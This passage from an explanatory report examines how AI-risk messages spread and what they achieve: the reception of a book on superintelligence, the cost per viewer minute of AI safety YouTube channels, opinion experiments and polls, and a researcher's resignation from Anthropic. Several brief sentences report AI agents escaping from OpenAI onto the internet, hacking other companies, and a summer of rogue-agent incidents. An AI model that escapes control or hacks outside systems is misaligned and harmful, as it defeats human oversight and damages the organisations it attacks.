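The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz both recommended the book to general readers, although they were much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares that catastrophe would follow. Collier objects that the details of the argument determine what people should do. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, a proposal that makes much less sense if progress is gradual. The disagreement is partly about what readers take away from the book. Readers who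 are only more worried after finishing it may support many kinds of precaution, but those who are fully persuaded will think that only a global halt can help, and may see little point in weaker laws or safety research.

Three months after publication, MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, but it saw promising signs. Mainstream reports on the AI industry now routinely mentioned rogue superintelligence, and several members of Congress, whom MIRI did not name, had said the book influenced their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026, according to a first-anniversary post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026). The same post describes AI agents that escaped onto the internet from OpenAI and hacked other companies in July 2026. Events like these would have alarmed people even without the book, so a rise in concern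 over that year is poor evidence of MIRI's impact.

Donors on the EA Forum pressed MIRI to say which of its projects had succeeded and how it knew. An employee answered that the book felt like "a slam dunk", but offered no measurement. By then MIRI was spending about $7.1 million a year and had roughly seven full-time communications staff, but it still wanted to hire someone to find out which arguments and formats worked. The book has continued to spread, and MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists editions in seven other languages. For 2026, however, MIRI planned to produce less new material and to help people who already had audiences.

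### What a dollar of video buys

Many of those people are on YouTube. In September 2025 Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to work out which channels gave donors the most for their money. Austin Chen works at Manifund, which funds some of these channels, and Marcus Abramovitch, who did most of the analysis, gives out grants through it. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM), a minute of watched video weighted by judgements about the audience and the message:

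QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × message fidelity × message alignment

Dividing the result by the cost gives QAVM per dollar. The first three terms give the total minutes watched. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or at a turning point in their careers. Fidelity covers how well a video conveys its point and how important that point is. Alignment runs from 1, for exactly the message the donor wants to spread, to −1, for its opposite.

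Abramovitch's figures for Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, illustrate the calculation. Abramovitch knew of about $300,000 in grants to Miles over three years, and from this assumed a total cost of $1 million over the decade. He estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes, assuming that a typical viewer sees a third of a video. That makes 31.6 viewer minutes per dollar before any weights. Fidelity is 1 by definition, because Abramovitch used Miles's average video as the standard for everyone else. If alignment is also 1, the highest possible score, Abramovitch's rating of 12 for Miles's audience gives 379 QAVM per dollar. A rating of 4, which he gave the audience of the animation channel Rational Animations, would have given 126.

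Abramovitch thought good AI safety channels achieved about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. The best-known channel in the field can comfortably exceed that range with one audience weight but can't reach it with the other. He chose an audience weight of 12 because nearly everyone he asked named Miles first, and a few said they worked in AI safety partly because of the videos. Michaël Trazzi, another AI safety video maker, replied that Miles came to mind because he was the earliest and shows his face on screen. Conversations like these also tend to miss viewers who watched the videos and did nothing.

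For comparison, Abramovitch calculated that a dollar of YouTube promotion buys about 8 viewer minutes. Paying people the average global income, roughly $6 an hour, to watch would buy 10. A Super Bowl advertisement also buys about 8, or 24 with a threefold weight for its mostly American audience. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video. Even so, the comparison is too favorable to the channels, because their scores can include much larger audience weights. Miles's channel delivers up to 47 times as much per dollar as YouTube promotion with these weights, but only about four times as much without them.

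Mistakes in the data mattered as much as the weights. Trazzi complained that the estimate for his short clips had the viewing time wrong by a factor of about ten and listed $24,000 of funding when he had received $8,000. With his own figures, his score rose from 18 to 389 QAVM per dollar, which weakened one of Abramovitch's main findings, that short videos give poor value. Trazzi had an obvious interest in a better score, but some of his other corrections concerned rivals. The estimate counted 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel, and the podcast had about 1 million. Trazzi also found that people watched about 12% of his most popular podcasts, not the 33% Abramovitch had assumed, and warned that some podcasts had bought part of their audience through advertising.

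Abramovitch's method is also better suited to donors than to people choosing a career. He subtracted a channel's revenue from its costs, since donors don't have to pay for what sponsors cover. *The Cognitive Revolution*, an interview podcast, cost an estimated $750,000 over two years, including the host's time, and earned $500,000. Subtracting the revenue triples its score, but the host still put in two years of work. The podcast is at least a counterexample to BlueDot's view that there is no clear way to make a living from this work.

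### Watching and acting

The formula treats a million people who watch for one minute as equal to ten thousand who watch for a hundred. Michael Dickens suspected the later minutes add much less than the first few. Abramovitch replied that the error was not large enough to matter much and that longer videos were far more likely to make people act. He said he ultimately wanted results like career changes, protests and letters to governments.

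Trazzi argued that in that case he should count those things directly. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations published a video to persuade viewers to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. Viewers sent more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every forty views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that drew 1.4 million views, but Trazzi understood from people involved that it produced far fewer emails. Anyone who wanted emails would have ranked the two videos in the wrong order by using minutes watched. But counting emails favours videos that ask for something quick, and Trazzi acknowledged that other videos may be the first step in a career change that takes years.

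80,000 Hours has released unusually detailed figures for its own channel, AI in Context. Its first long video, in 2025, dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario about how advanced AI might end in disaster. The second was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, and the episode in which it called itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours had expected the first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, and the second had 2.7 million. Including staff time, the first cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour watched, and the second cost about $174,000, or about 40 cents per hour watched.

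| Use of the money | Approximate viewer minutes per dollar, before weights |
|---|---|
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 8 |
| Paying people $6 an hour to watch | 10 |
| Robert Miles's channel | 32 |
| AI in Context, "MechaHitler" video | 150 |
| AI in Context, *AI 2027* video | 530 |

A beginner is unlikely to get numbers like these. 80,000 Hours could announce the first video to its 500,000 newsletter subscribers, and it hired a professional film crew and had a former actor present. The subject also helped, since other channels' videos about *AI 2027* did unusually well too. The same team's second video had a bigger budget but got less than a third of the views.

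The value of an hour of viewing is much harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours guesses it is between 1/3 and 1/300 of the value of an hour reading its website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be the people it wants to reach, and they are less attentive, but they are less likely to have found 80,000 Hours without the video. On these figures, the equivalent of one hour of reading cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video, and between about $1.20 and $120 for the second. 80,000 Hours says even the pessimistic end compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile.

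The range is so wide mostly because little is known about who watches the videos and whether they act differently afterwards. When a reader asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the head of the project replied that the team had not yet settled on a final measure and so did not know how much impact it was having. The team's main obstacle to making more videos was scriptwriting, and it was trying to hire writers. Someone with that skill may therefore add more by joining an established channel than by starting one.

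### Paid creators

Most of the channels that Abramovitch studied rely on donations. Rational Animations had received about $4.4 million in grants, including almost $2.8 million from Coefficient Giving under its old name. A grant through Manifund paid Trazzi $2,000 a week. Chen was considering a fellowship for new creators. Low-budget films can also reach many people. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd that won a Future of Life Institute contest, had about 500,000 views by autumn 2025, and Trazzi believed it had cost less than $20,000. If people watched a third of it on average, that would be over 200 viewer minutes per dollar.

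Grants to creators raise the same questions about selection and disclosure as Tarbell's fellowships, but an independent YouTuber has less protection from a funder's influence because there is no newsroom editor overseeing the script. Industry also appears to pay creators who support it, based on Model Republic's investigation of pro-industry influencers. Its publisher, The Midas Project, is a critic of AI companies, so it had more reason to look for payments from industry than from safety donors.

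In Abramovitch's formula, a minute of the opposite message scores negatively and cancels out a minute of the preferred one. If both sides bought attention at 8 minutes per dollar, the side with more money would win, and AI companies can outspend any safety charity. An audience that trusts a creator is harder to buy, but creators could lose that trust if viewers learned about a funder from someone other than the creator.

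## Effects on opinion and policy, and the charges of hype and backlash

Researchers have run experiments on how messages about AI risk change people's beliefs. The evidence on later effects, from the issue's salience to policy, is mostly polls and the order of events, so causes are much harder to infer.

### How far messages change beliefs

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, asked 500 American and Dutch adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century. It then showed them a news article or video about the danger and asked again. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the most likely causes of extinction before and after, and about 40% either added AI to the list or moved it up. Videos had a larger effect than articles, although participants generally trusted mainstream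 outlets more than YouTube channels.

The study had no control group, and people asked the same question before and after a video can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. A survey at Harvard in March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), had the same weakness. It covered 89 people who attended a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would end in extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The attendees were not typical of the public, since 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority.

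The Harvard result varied with how much attendees knew about the subject. Among those who knew little, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them. This is encouraging for writers who can reach newcomers, but a sceptic could reply that the arguments work best on the people least able to find fault with them.

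The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three randomised experiments run during 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 points higher in another. These changes are small, but the participants had read very little.

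None of these studies tested whether the effect lasted. Reaching people once may therefore achieve much less than the experiments suggest, and reaching them every week may achieve more.

Public awareness of AI risk has clearly grown over several years. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports repeated surveys in which Americans list three things that could cause human extinction within a century. The share who mention AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. The latest figure comes from about 300 respondents and has a margin of error of roughly five points, and the organisation doesn't think the exact number means much. It suspects that faster AI progress, a summer of incidents with rogue AI agents and the media attention they received caused the recent rise.

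### Why concern need not move votes

The trend in general unease about AI is different. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center surveys cited in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The share rose to 52% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in June 2026. Concern kept rising among adults under 30 but fell among those aged 50 to 64. Three years of books, videos and articles about AI risk have not visibly increased the overall share, though the survey question is about daily life, not catastrophe.

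Answers to questions about catastrophe depend heavily on the wording. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans told YouGov in October 2025 that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 people, taken eight months later, in which only 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely. The fear is very unlikely to have halved while awareness was rising. Some respondents may also say "likely" without meaning much by it. In an earlier YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25% thought the same of an alien invasion.

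The Argument's poll also shows how little this belief affects people's priorities. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court ruling that protected abortion rights. Polls showed beforehand that ending it would be unpopular, but not how much doing so would hurt Republicans. If Jain is right, communication may matter most after a crisis, when people who have already heard an explanation decide what the government should do.

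AI was still a secondary issue in the November 2026 midterm elections. In an October poll, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), where voters had to choose a single issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

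Voters who do care about AI also need a candidate to vote for, but in July 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Politicians had little reason to fear these voters, at least in the spring. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 6% included AI or data centres and 93% included inflation and the cost of living.

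Data centres have more obvious potential as an election issue. Large majorities of midterm voters opposed building them in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Blocking data centres could slow AI development, but voters who object to the noise or the electricity bill may not support any rules about dangerous models, and a politician could satisfy them by moving the data centre to another county.

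Worry about extinction has also become more partisan. In 2023, about equal shares of liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the share was 61% among liberals and 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Conservatives' concern barely changed, so this isn't a backlash in the strict sense. But if concern about AI starts to look like a liberal cause, laws that need votes from both parties will be harder to pass, and communicators who appeal mainly to liberals could add to that problem.

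### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Some critics think the message itself is harmful. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the sociologist Alex Hanna have argued for years that talk of extinction draws attention to a speculative future and away from people AI companies are harming now, through biased decisions, exploited labour and misinformation. They also argue that such talk advertises the companies' products by making them sound very powerful. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* criticises that editorial.

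These are separate claims. Extinction talk could flatter the companies without distracting anyone, or distract people without helping the companies.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether extinction stories distract people from other worries. If so, people who read these stories should rate immediate harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the difference between the two groups. A dash means the experiment did not include that question.

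| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the differences are in the opposite direction from what the distraction claim predicts. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for making many comparisons, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold and did not recur in June with a larger sample. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

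The experiments did not measure distraction in institutions, where it would probably do the most damage. Editors have limited space and legislative committees have limited time for hearings, so it is harder for them to cover two issues at once than for a person to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

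Worry about at least one nearer harm, job loss, has grown alongside awareness of extinction risk. McClain and Park report that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% to 71% between 2024 and 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of workers who feared technology could make their own job obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27%. The experiments show no sign that job worries would have risen even faster without the talk of extinction, though that remains possible.

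### Does it help the companies?

The claim that extinction talk is advertising has some support. Chief executives of AI companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Investors can infer from such a proposal that the company expects to build something superhuman, and limits that companies set for themselves may cost them less than limits set by law.

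But AI companies often don't welcome coverage of AI risk, as they would if all of it were good for business. OpenAI complained to NBC about the funding of a critical story and abandoned its exit agreements only after Piper exposed them. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful AI systems, while *TIME* reported that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. The company opposed California's main AI safety bill in 2024. Coverage that supposedly advertises AI companies hasn't made people like them, either. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

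Companies probably benefit from vague talk about how powerful AI will be, and are harmed by binding rules and specific reports of what they have done. Journalists can respond to the criticism by covering executives' predictions less and contracts, incidents and lobbying more. Even if talk of extinction benefits a company, that doesn't show whether the danger is real.

Karnofsky worries that talk of AI's power encourages people to build it. The best-known evidence for this is a February 2023 tweet in which Altman said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most kinds of work. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the idea, helped DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but he knew first-hand why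 OpenAI was founded.

His examples are a few founders and investors who heard the argument early. A reporter addressing the general public in 2026 is in a very different position, because anyone able to fund an AI company already knows the technology is powerful. The Existential Risk Observatory's 2023 study found no rise in support for military involvement in AI development among people who had seen its articles and videos. Asked to choose in a September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans said developing AI safely was more important than keeping a lead over other countries, while 23% preferred keeping the lead, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). But Karnofsky was particularly concerned about national security officials, and there is no comparable evidence about them.

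### Jacob Coxon's resignation

All of these arguments came up again in autumn 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had moved there that summer after training models at OpenAI for about three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the post had 104 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then said publicly that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

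Coxon reached most of this audience without a reporter's help, and so many outlets covered the resignation that one more article repeating his warning would have added almost nothing. Reporters could add more by checking what he knew and who he was. Two critics with very different politics complained that reporters had not done this.

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode attacks the coverage as credulous. He complains that Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and provided no evidence that AI was about to kill everyone. He thinks doomsday stories help companies exaggerate what their software can do and prepare the way for laws that protect them from competition, while letting news outlets chase clicks without challenging anyone powerful. Bode is right that a researcher's alarm alone is weak evidence. But he leaves out Coxon's years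 at OpenAI, and he describes the warning as a claim that software has already become sentient, when the post that Hopkins quotes is about companies racing to build something in the future.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked on building general intelligence, alleged that the resignation was part of an orchestrated media strategy. Goertzel (2026) writes in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college that had reportedly received effective altruist money. Coxon also reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from the foundation behind Open Philanthropy, though Goertzel admits the exact figure is "online gossip".

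If these details are correct, Coxon was worried about AI before he worked on it, and knowing that would have helped readers understand the story. But the details are not evidence that anyone planned the resignation with him. People who fear AI often take jobs at AI companies, partly because 80,000 Hours has advised some of them to, and some will eventually leave in protest. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears are sincere. As with Tarbell's fellows, reporters could have weakened the accusation by disclosing the connections in their first stories.

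General opinion of AI barely moved despite the attention. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36% a month earlier. The margin of error was three points, so the change could easily be chance. Yet 69% had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

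Coxon's warning may still have made some people care more about a danger they already believed in. Showing this would require asking voters the same question about AI's importance shortly before and after 8 September, and nobody appears to have published such a poll.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump's tone on AI risk changed a good deal more than his policy. He first reacted, on 14 September, by calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By 4 October he was announcing an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks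 can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Members of Congress proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. The third, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

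Other events besides the coverage of Coxon's resignation came before all this and may help explain it. OpenAI's agents had escaped in July. The Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, before Coxon resigned, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Later that month the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind most websites, rushed out fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI. Trump was also facing midterm elections and preparing to discuss AI with President Xi of China.

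Any of these events could have changed minds in Washington, and most of them also generated news stories, so coverage and political action would have risen together even if no article had influenced an official. But many officials presumably learned about the incidents from the press, so both the events and the reporting may deserve credit. A reporter's contribution depends on whether officials would have heard about an incident anyway, and whether they would have understood it equally well.

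Better evidence would have to come from the people involved. Drafts of the bills from before September would suggest that the coverage at most helped the bills advance. A reporter would have a much stronger claim to influence if a sponsor could name the story that prompted a particular clause. MIRI's report that its book influenced unnamed members of Congress is much weaker evidence than that.
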